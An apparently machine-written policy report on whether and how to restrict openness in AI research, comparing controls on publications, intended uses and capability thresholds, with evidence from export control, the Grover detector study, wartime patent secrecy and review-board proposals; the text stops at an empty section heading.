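# Restricting openness in AI research: controls on publications, intended applications and technical features

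## Openness in AI research and what a restriction can target

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually public. Researchers in universities and companies have usually posted their papers online for free, often with the code and data behind the results and in many cases the finished system. Since about 2018 some researchers, and later some governments, have argued that a few of these results could help criminals or hostile states enough to justify withholding some material. They disagree about whether a restriction should apply to the publication, the intended use of the work, or a technical property of the system, such as a high score on a test of dangerous skills.

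### What researchers share, and why

Research can leave a laboratory in several forms, some much more useful to the recipient than others. A bare idea, such as a remark in a talk that a certain method works, helps least. A paper describes the method and the results. Code lets a reader run the method, and data lets the reader repeat the training. The trained model is the finished product. Most current AI systems learn by adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until their outputs are good enough, and the weights are the expensive part. If a developer posts the weights publicly (open weights), anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A developer can also keep the weights and let customers send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). This is one kind of structured access, in which people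 can use a model without having a copy of it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) places forms of openness on a single scale, from a vague description up to source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reach the same capability. For example, many groups publish the source code of a learning algorithm without its hyperparameters, the settings a programmer picks before training starts, and without them the program does not work very well. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) instead distinguishes what a group releases, when, and to whom. Although openness is the default expectation, the paper observes that few laboratories publish everything needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical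 and commercial reasons.

AI research is open by default mostly for the same reasons as other science. A reader cannot easily check a reported test score without the code and data that produced it. Progress is faster when newcomers can start from the best recent system, and free release spreads the benefits beyond a few rich institutions. Outsiders also find faults that developers miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that open weights help the research community detect flaws in models and that they support safety research in particular. It also warns that once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy or ensure that every copy gets a safety update.

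Researchers have strongly defended the norm of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its papers behind a subscription, and the growing number of top conferences that require code and datasets. Their clearest example of the conflict is the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, which includes both a principle that AI research should remain open and accessible to all and a principle that it is prudent to restrict open access where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

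### How open the field is in 2026

Measured by the volume of papers, AI research is more open than ever. Researchers post preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, on arXiv, a server that also covers physics, mathematics and several other sciences. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026). On October 1 the server limited each submitter to two papers a month, but October submissions still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some of this growth comes from papers with little substance that AI tools helped to write, so the count overstates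 how much knowledge researchers are sharing. The server adopted the cap to protect its volunteer moderators, and the cap applies whether or not a result is dangerous.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, examines 95 notable models from 2025, taken from a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, the most common form of access. They withheld the training code for 80 models and made it open source for only four, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data went into them or how long training took, so outsiders have to estimate these figures.

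Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall occurred because the scorers made several indicators stricter and added new companies that scored badly. But the scoring changes don't explain why the share of companies willing to prepare a report for the index dropped from 74% to 30%.

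Many developers, meanwhile, release their models' weights. Unrestricted release was the second most common arrangement among the 2025 models that Stanford HAI counted, and uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. Some open models are strong for their size, such as OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But open weights do not guarantee open research, because a person can download a model and still know very little about what went into it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both let people download their models, and they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

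A rule on publishing papers would affect different parts of the field from a rule on releasing model weights. The leading companies already withhold much of what a publication rule would cover, at least for their best models, while other developers give away the trained weights that the second rule would cover.

### The 2018 proposals

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, made the first prominent case for rethinking openness. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before, and its 26 contributors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI. Most of the report surveys how attackers might use AI, for instance to automate tailored scam emails or to fake a voice. Because publishing every new capability by default also helps attackers, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding, and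 offered four options for study.

*Pre-publication risk assessment* means working out what would happen if a capability became widely available, and using that to decide whether to publish and how much. This was already common in computer security, where people who find a flaw often publish a demonstration that it exists without the finished attack, and commonly give the affected company time to fix the flaw before saying anything in public. Brundage and colleagues imagined an institution that would hold an AI result until defences were ready, while the researchers kept their credit for getting there first. They were unsure whether such measures would be premature.

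*Central access licensing* uses the API arrangement for security. A provider can cap the number of requests, which makes a mass attack more expensive, and can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it grounds to sue. The report identifies several weaknesses. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by querying it enough times. Well-meaning researchers, like everyone else, can't see how the model works. Concentrating AI services in a few providers also increases the harm those providers could do if they misbehave, and some people at the workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat.

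A third proposal was *selective sharing* among organisations that meet certain conditions, such as good information security or a willingness to accept random inspections. A tool for automated hacking, for example, might go to trusted groups who would use it to find and fix security holes. The last option was to study what *other dual-use fields*, whose work can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, had done. Biologists had already spent years arguing over experiments that make organisms more dangerous in order to understand them.

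The report that set out these options also warned that worries about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is corporate competitiveness. It said that anyone who restricts a release should give the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. This was a fair worry in 2018, when, by the report's own account, researchers who withheld AI results usually did so to protect intellectual property. It is more pressing now that the biggest developers publish so little, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is protecting its lead or the public.

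Security research, where fear of misuse ought to be strongest, offers a little evidence on why researchers withhold their work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built to attack computer systems. Half released their code or prompts, and 70% of those acknowledged that the work was dual-use, compared with 44% of the half that withheld them. If fear of misuse were driving the secrecy, one would expect the reverse. The sample is small, and a paper's silence about dual use does not prove that the researchers were unconcerned, but the pattern fits the 2018 suspicion that much withholding has other causes.

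### What researchers say they would accept

Brundage and colleagues left open what kinds of review AI researchers would accept. The most direct evidence is a survey published in 2021, which drew 524 responses from people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. Respondents were overwhelmingly against colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less troubled by other military work, particularly logistics. *Thorny Roses* (2023) cites a later poll of language-technology specialists, in which 59% agreed that it is unethical to build systems that others can easily misuse.

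People can easily agree that institutions should review research, but we cannot infer from this how they would react if a reviewer refused their own paper.

Newer surveys address the question only indirectly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024 to a survey that asked each researcher to name one worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use at 9.9%. Only 3% named a threat to human existence. Nearly 100,000 people were invited, so those who answered may well care more about these matters than their colleagues do. Another survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), found that about 70% of respondents thought that publishing rejected manuscripts under their authors' names could deter junk submissions written by AI.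 This finding is about open reviewing rather than withholding results, but it suggests that researchers still favour more disclosure as a response to problems. Researchers clearly worry about misuse, but it is much less clear whether they would now accept a review that could block publication.

### Three targets, one paper

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency was weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). Suppose that a university group in this field writes a paper showing that an AI model can find weaknesses in ciphers, the algorithms that scramble messages and payments so that only the holder of a key can read them. The paper explains how the group instructed the model and checked its guesses, and it comes with code and a list of the flaws found. An engineer who maintains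 one of the ciphers would want all of this to repair it, while a thief would want it to exploit the flaws.

Under a control on publications, a reviewer reads the work before release and may delay it, cut parts of it or refuse it. This control can be precise, because the reviewer sees the specific flaws a paper reports and can let the general finding through while removing the code and the list of flaws. It also works however modest the model was. If a group got its result from a small, freely available model and a clever search procedure, the dangerous part is the procedure, which the paper describes.

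A rule requiring review before publication controls only the paper. The model itself does not change, and another group may find the same flaws a month later, which limits what any delay can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus on judging open releases by marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The same test makes sense for a paper. Review also deprives defenders of a warning unless someone tells them privately, and it does not stop criminals who never planned to publish.

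A control on intended applications would allow the paper to be published but prohibit using its method to break into other people's systems. Engineers and teachers could still use everything in the paper for their own work. The penalty would fall on the person who does the harm, whether they used a large model or a script on a laptop.

A rule about use is hard to enforce because an engineer repairing a cipher and a thief breaking it to rob a bank run the same code on the same model and get the same answer. They differ only in what they do with it. An authority therefore has to judge purpose from who the user is, or wait until the user acts, when the money may already be gone. Access through a service helps somewhat, because the provider can see the requests and close an account, but a developer who releases open weights can't see how people use the model. A rule about use also has little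 effect on people who are already breaking the law or who live outside its jurisdiction.

A control on technical features applies to any model with a certain measurable property, regardless of what is published about it or what its users intend. For example, a rule might require any model that breaks more than a set share of practice ciphers to stay behind a controlled service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for a similar restriction in biology, on the grounds that it would be irresponsible to release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, such as one with the skills of an expert virologist. This kind of control is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to judge intentions. The developer can test the model before release, and the rule applies before anyone has written a paper or planned a use.

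But the line can restrict too much or too little. A model that is good at breaking ciphers is probably good at a lot of other mathematics, and the rule would restrict all of it, for everybody. Meanwhile, the university group may have used a model that scored below the line. The rule would then miss the paper, even though readers could learn from it how to get above-the-line results from a below-the-line model. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges a version of this problem when it warns that improvements made after release can take a model well beyond what its safety tests found. The rule also depends on the quality of the test, which someone has to write before anyone quite knows what the skill looks like.

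Restrictions on publications, applications and technical features each address only some of the risks. Restricting publications works best when the danger lies in a method, and restricting technical features works best when it lies in the model itself. Restricting applications suits work that most people would use harmlessly, provided someone can monitor how it is used. Governments and companies can also combine these restrictions, for example by requiring that models above a technical threshold be available only through an API and then policing use through that API.

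### How export control works

Governments already know two of these three targets from export control, the law on what people may send abroad. An exporter who wants to ship a controlled item applies for a licence from a government agency, which may agree, refuse or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for most dual-use goods. Controlled items can include software and technical know-how as well as machines, so emailing a file to another country can be an export. Under the American rule on deemed exports, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also be an export.

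Two kinds of rule determine whether an exporter needs a licence. A list-based control applies to items that meet a written technical description, which usually includes numbers. The US list, for example, has long covered certain encryption products whose keys exceed a stated length. If a product matches an entry, whether it needs a licence depends on the destination and any exemptions. An end-use control, also called a catch-all, applies to any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows that the buyer is a forbidden party or intends to use the item for a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles or chemical weapons.

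The list thus restricts technical features, and the catch-all restricts intended applications. The cipher example suggests how each can fail. A list goes out of date as technology changes, and it does not cover a product just under the stated number. A catch-all avoids these gaps, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and a careful buyer will not reveal the intended use. Neither works as a general check on publications, since American export rules mostly exempt published information. If the university group put its paper on a public server, the thief abroad could read it without anyone having applied for a licence.

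## What withholding research gains and what it costs

Withholding research sometimes makes others less safe, although people who restrict it assume it makes them safer. In the cipher example, if the thieves were about to find the flaws themselves, secrecy mainly hurts the engineers who could have repaired them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so its answer is only one part of a decision about whether to publish.

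### What attackers and defenders gain

A publication does little for attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, a situation that Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may make the discovery themselves (independent discovery) or learn it from one another, so one skilled attacker can supply many others. They may also get it from another research group's paper, which researchers often give as a reason to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set that reason aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice for a conference or funder, which can set a rule, but it is less help to a researcher who knows that a rival group is about to publish the same finding.

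Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything a misuser needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) expects more people to have enough skill to do harm as free tools and manuals accumulate, a trend he calls deskilling. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

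A publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to have found it themselves. A government agency with its own AI researchers may need no help, and a petty criminal may not understand the paper. Who falls in the zone depends on what is released. A deep scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly found it. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong group can rebuild it from a good paper. Trained weights help anyone who can't afford to train a model. A researcher who worries mainly about amateurs could publish the paper and withhold the code, although other people's follow-up work may soon supply it.

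How much defenders gain from publication also depends on what they would have known anyway. They learn nothing from a warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology, but learning about a particular hole in a system with many hidden ones helps them a lot. The gain also depends on how many people start working on a defence after reading the paper, and on whether a defence is possible. Some weaknesses can be fixed with a small change, others are part of how the system works, and a few attacks overwhelm any defence. Even a good fix has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but replacing door locks requires thousands of landlords to spend money.

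### Why the lesson of software bugs may not carry over

When AI researchers debated releasing text generators such as OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, both sides took their arguments from computer security, where researchers customarily warn the vendor before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this custom often makes sense for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may already know about the flaw being published.

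In other fields, publishing research does less to help defenders. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. By his own account, there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The imbalance would have been greater if scientists had published how to enrich uranium in the 1960s. Countries would have learned how to destroy each other's cities but almost nothing about protecting their own, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build bunkers.

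According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the weaknesses that AI exploits are often hard to fix, like those in locks, because AI imitates human activity and so interferes with social habits. They cite a fraud in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to. Researchers could warn the public to distrust what it hears and reads, but people who follow that advice will also doubt things that are true.

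Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that automatic detection, the usual answer, will be enough. Attackers can train their system against a detector until its output goes undetected. Even a good detector of fake voices would have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes mistake real voices for fakes. It also matters who the defenders are. When the misuse happens on a platform such as Facebook, the defender is a rich company with many AI researchers, which could probably have found the result without help, whereas small-time attackers could not.

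They conclude, tentatively, that publishing makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, though they have no count of cases to support this. The argument is strong for systems that imitate people, but weaker for systems that attack software, where the old reasons for disclosure still partly apply. In the cipher example, a vendor could patch a mistake in one program within weeks, so publication after a short warning would probably help. But if the paper showed that the cipher itself was weak, then, as in the master-key case, everyone who relied on it would have to switch.

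### A worked example

A small calculation, which is this report's own and uses invented numbers, shows how these factors interact. Let H be the harm from one successful misuse. Let q be the chance that someone attempts it: q0 if the researchers withhold the result and q1 if they publish. Let m be the share of attempts that defenders stop once they have read the publication. Then:

- expected harm if withheld = H × q0
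- expected harm if published = H × q1 × (1 − m)

With H set at 100, three cases come out as follows.

| Case | q0 | q1 | m | Harm if withheld | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defence | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Strong defence | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak defence, but attackers would probably find it anyway | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |

Publishing reduces harm whenever m is greater than 1 − q0/q1. For publication to be justified on security grounds, defenders must stop more than 60% of attempts when q0 is 0.04, but only a little over 10% when q0 is 0.09. The condition doesn't depend on H, so a bigger potential harm makes the decision matter more but doesn't change which choice is safer.

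The model leaves out a good deal, including anything defenders would stop if the researchers didn't publish. If defenders in the third case would also make the discovery and stop half the attempts on their own, withholding gives 100 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 4.5, slightly better than the 5 from publishing. So "someone would have found it anyway" is a poor argument for publishing if defenders would have found it too.

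Researchers could also tell the defenders privately, an option the model leaves out. In the first case that would give 100 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 2, better than either publishing or staying silent, provided the result stays secret. In the model, every attempt is equally harmful and the numbers are fixed, but in reality attackers learn to get round defences and other researchers turn a difficult paper into an easy tool. The model also excludes every benefit unrelated to security. In the first case publication adds one unit of expected harm, and a result useful in medicine might easily outweigh that. The biggest problem in practice is that nobody knows q or m, so a person who already wants to publish can always assume a high m.

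### The Grover experiment

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was an early attempt to measure something like m. It introduced Grover, a language model that writes a news article to match a given headline, date, author and website. Human raters scored articles for trustworthiness on a scale that went up to 3. They gave propaganda from real websites an average of 2.19 and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42.

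The team then used Grover to detect its own writing. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and tested it on new ones. They reported that the best existing detectors were right 73% of the time and Grover 92%, against 50% for guessing. The comparison somewhat overstates Grover's advantage, because the winning version had 1.5 billion parameters and no rival had more than 355 million. Among detectors of that smaller size, tested on articles from the largest generator, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1% and Google's BERT 68.0%, which cuts Grover's lead from 19 points to about 9.

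Grover has this advantage because of how a text generator picks words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. To keep the text coherent, programmers often cut off the unlikely tail, so that the program picks only from the words that make up, say, the top 96% of the probability. People also use words from the tail. If each word in a human article has a 96% chance of falling in the top group, the chance that all n words do is 0.96 to the power n, which is under 2% for a passage of 100 words. A long article with no unlikely words therefore looks artificial, but only to a detector that can identify which words the generator ranked as unlikely. A copy of the generator can do this because it ranks words in nearly the same way. Forgers cannot avoid detection by leaving the tail in, because the text then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer.

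Zellers and colleagues argued from this that keeping generators private would leave the public with little recourse. They also estimated that collecting the data and training Grover would cost an adversary about $35,000, which means a high q0 in the worked example. They shared the larger models with researchers who asked, and made them public some months later.

Their detector needed samples of the forger's work. When it trained on between 16 and 256 articles from the forger's model, with the rest of its training text from a smaller Grover, accuracy was around 78%. Without the smaller Grover's text, accuracy was close to chance. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the team later found that a forger can produce fakes that are harder to catch by running articles through the detector and keeping only those that pass, unless defenders retrain it on many of those fakes. That is a reason to give a detector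 to platforms and researchers but not to everyone. The experiment supports sharing a generator with people who build detectors, which is a narrower policy than releasing it publicly.

Later results were less encouraging. Adelani and colleagues found that models such as Grover and GPT-2 could not accurately detect fake product reviews, according to *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020). *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (2023), a student project by Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, exposed weaknesses in Grover's detector by making targeted changes to the articles it judged. OpenAI released a general detector of AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. These systems are all old, so the results do not settle how well anyone can detect the output of 2026 models. If a model is still the best detector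 of its own text, as Grover was, then companies that keep their best models private are the only ones able to run the best detectors for them.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers what would happen if AI developers in general published their code and ideas promptly. Bostrom expects mostly good effects in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He is less sure whether requiring openness would speed up research. It would weaken the hope of a temporary monopoly, which is part of why firms invest, but sharing also saves them from duplicating each other's work.

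His main worry is the last stage of building AI that surpasses human abilities. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the race is closer. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. It can take that time if it leads by two years, but if it leads by only a few weeks, someone less careful would overtake it. As more developers get near the front, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the rest could accept the slowdown.

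This problem can arise without anyone intending harm and without any single paper causing it, so a reviewer who checked papers one at a time for possible misuse would miss it. How serious it is depends on how far behind rivals actually are.

Bostrom thinks sharing safety methods is plainly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Much depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to want AI quickly, because it might save them, while someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about the risk of extinction.

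Bostrom sees a case for sharing code and scientific results early on, when anything published would spread anyway before the final stage, and keeping them secret later. But he points out that this plan undermines one of the main reasons to favour openness, which is that it might prevent a monopoly over advanced AI. A developer who keeps the option of becoming secretive later cannot credibly promise to share. When he wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest work. The leading companies have since become much more secretive. This roughly fits the plan, but commercial interest explains the change at least as well.

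### What divides the two camps

Some researchers value openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction on principle. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements instead come from differing beliefs about risks, efficacy and future needs. Some people mainly fear malicious use, while others fear that restrictions will give a few wealthy groups and nations control over AI. Some doubt that withholding a result achieves anything when another group is likely to release the same thing, while others think even a short delay would give defenders time to prepare. People also disagree about whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, in which case it makes sense to develop procedures before anyone needs them.

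In the worked example, people who disagree about efficacy disagree about the gap between q0 and q1, and about m. This should be the easiest disagreement to resolve, because people can observe how quickly others reproduce a withheld result. The equations leave out the fear of concentrated power, which may be why the two camps so often fail to address each other's arguments. The argument about future needs has changed the most since 2019. AI systems are now far more capable than they were then, so the case for having procedures ready is much stronger, though this doesn't mean that reviewers should often refuse.

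### Measured costs of secrecy

Most of the arguments so far are theoretical, but economists have measured what restrictions did to research in two other fields.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied patents in the Second World War. From July 1940 the US patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and from 1941 those who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions that included radar, synthetic materials and cryptography. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared these inventions with other patents from the same year and technical class, so that general differences between 1940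 and 1945 would not distort the result.

Among applicants outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents filed in 1940. Applications that officials had reviewed and left public showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself was responsible. The gap appeared in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented roughly one generation of follow-up work, after which inventors picked up the ideas again. Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared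 in Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents.

But secrecy did limit the spread of technical knowledge, as the government wanted. New technical words from secret patents stayed rare in other patents and in books until 1945, when their use jumped. The study therefore supports arguments both for and against withholding research.

The 15% figure may not apply to AI research. The orders denied inventors patent rights as well as readers, so inventors lost a possible monopoly, which a university group doesn't lose by withholding its code. Gross found no detectable effect on citations for the government's research contractors. They could ask permission to show secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers, and this selective sharing may have prevented much of the harm.

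The second study concerns laboratory mice. DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of genetically engineering mice. Academics who wanted the mice had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

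*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, working paper, 2009) tracks citations to the papers that first described 2,171 engineered mice. Agreements eased access to 130 of the mice and left the terms for the other 2,041 unchanged. Annual citations to the papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 30% relative to the rest. After a short period for the agreements to take effect, the increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Most of the new citations came from researchers who had never cited that mouse before, and the topics of the citing research became more varied. The published version (2016) reports no reduction in the creation of new mice, although easier access might be expected to weaken the incentive to create them.

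The papers about these mice were already open to anyone, and the agreements changed access to the mice themselves. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a trained model, and the study is weak evidence about withholding papers. Under the agreements, researchers still had to sign a form and order the mice from a central non-profit laboratory, so the result is encouraging for structured access, provided that the terms are cheap and simple.

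Neither study estimates the harm that restrictions may have prevented, and citations measure activity, which is only loosely related to usefulness. Still, both studies found that restrictions reduced later work by other people, and a reviewer who looks only at misuse will miss this loss.

### Safety research, scrutiny and power

Secrecy has three further drawbacks that are harder to measure, and the first is that it hinders safety research. Outsiders can't make a system safer if they can't examine it. They can't make it more powerful either, but Bostrom suspects that secrecy holds back safety more than capability. A team can more easily fool itself about its system's safety than about its abilities, which tests reveal quickly, so safety work gains more from outside scrutiny. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone shares the benefit and they have no product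 to sell.

A developer can meet much of this objection by publishing its safety methods and giving selected researchers access to the system. But a developer that selects the researchers can leave out likely critics, and researchers who depend on it for access have a reason to soften their criticism. Having an independent body choose the researchers would help.

Secrecy also makes it harder to hold developers to account. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that openness lets outsiders see some of what AI laboratories are working on, which they need in order to judge the ethics and safety of the work. Bostrom argues that society mostly needs to know what developers are planning and what their systems can do, and that developers can disclose this without releasing technical details or code. For example, a government can learn that a model can break ciphers without having a copy of it. However, outsiders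 cannot easily verify a company's account of its own test results, so this approach works only if inspectors can repeat the tests.

Of the drawbacks of withholding research, the concentration of power provokes the strongest feelings. Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that many people fear leaving the creation of human-level AI, and the choice of its values, to a few. In a passage quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that proprietary AI systems that control what everyone reads are a considerably greater danger in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones.

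Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that well-established procedures and institutions for publication decisions would reduce the problem, because laboratories could no longer use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Such measures would help less when the concern is sincere, because a developer that withholds a dangerous model for good reasons still ends up as the only one that has it.

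Bostrom also questions whether openness spreads power as well as its supporters hope. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever can buy the most computing power, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. If progress instead depends on one final idea, a small group that finds it could combine it with the shared knowledge and overtake everyone. Open weights spread power more directly than open algorithms do, because the developer has already paid for the training, but a large model still needs a lot of hardware to run.

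## Controlling publications: review, delay and partial release

Because withholding research has drawbacks, a reviewer should hold back as little of a paper as possible, for as short a time as possible. The AI field has no standard procedure for this, but several groups have designed one. Reviewers can also learn from two well-documented attempts to restrict publication, one involving a text generator in 2019 and the other a pair of bird flu papers a few years earlier.

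### How a review works

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, offers the most detailed design for AI companies. It proposes that each company have a "catastrophic risk review board" with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance (long-term policy) and security teams.

Suppose the group with the cipher paper works for such a company. Before release, the researchers would send their draft to about five volunteers from these teams, who would read the abstract, skim the rest and decide whether the paper needs a review. Most papers would not need one. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues guess that a board would fully review between three and ten decisions at the publication rates of the time. The cipher paper would get a full review. The reviewers would read it closely, consider the short-term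 and long-term effects of sharing it, and write a recommendation for the company's leaders, perhaps within two weeks.

The researchers also fill in a questionnaire. For one question, they suppose that the release caused a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or a billion dollars of losses, and describe how it could have happened. If their account is at least somewhat plausible, they should consider releasing the work another way. They also consider how much the work would help careless competitors, and what would happen if every company released work of this kind. Finally, they propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why.

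The board can recommend for or against publication, or recommend publishing a version with some details removed. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and charities, describes several ways to release work later or in part. Researchers can wait until defences are ready or until a particular event happens, such as another group coming close to the same result. They can also announce a release date in advance so that everyone has time to prepare. They can release weaker versions first and watch how people use them, or give the work only to people they trust. For the cipher paper, the best choice might be to send the list of flaws to the engineers who maintain the ciphers, publish the general finding, and set a date for releasing the code.

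The weakest part of Wasil and colleagues' design is that each company chooses whether the board's decisions are binding. The reviewers are employees, and Wasil and colleagues admit that a reviewer may fear retaliation for opposing a paper that the company's leaders are keen on. They also warn that researchers may treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

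### Other designs, and the problem of credit

The Partnership on AI addressed the same problem for the whole field in a 2021 white paper, which makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Wasil and colleagues were thinking of a few rich companies and mostly of catastrophes, but the Partnership also had to consider small organisations that can't afford a review board. It suggested a shared pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, people from affected communities and science-fiction writers. Outside experts have less reason to fear a company's leaders, but the company has to trust them with unpublished work.

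The Partnership also explains why AI researchers can't simply copy the computer-security custom of warning the vendor first. If someone invents a way to make realistic fake video, there is no vendor to warn, because the weakness is in human eyesight. The inventor could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work, so someone would have to check who actually does.

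In March 2019 the Partnership and OpenAI tried out a review at a dinner. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish inventions such as a video generator or a tool that finds software flaws. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, participants thought a review could probably only delay a result, since other laboratories would reach it within months or a few years. The useful question was therefore what anyone would do with the extra time. In a small survey afterwards, 20 researchers split between keeping almost everything open, reviewing work before publication, and sharing it within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricts openness, everyone should follow the same rules.

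Without common rules, a researcher who delays publication may lose the credit to someone who doesn't, and a company that delays a system to make it safer may see a competitor launch a similar one first. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers protect their credit by writing up the result, giving it a secure digital timestamp and storing it in an encrypted private archive, along with a short statement of why they are withholding it. They would publish when another team releases something similar enough, or after a set time if nobody does. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had found it first.

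The archive would only weaken one reason to hurry, since the two teams would probably split the citations. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as "similar enough", and useful safety findings might sit in the archive for years. More fundamentally, the least cautious team would still decide when the knowledge becomes public. The arrangement would prevent harm only if the delay gives defenders useful time, or if nobody else finds the result.

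### Impact statements at conferences

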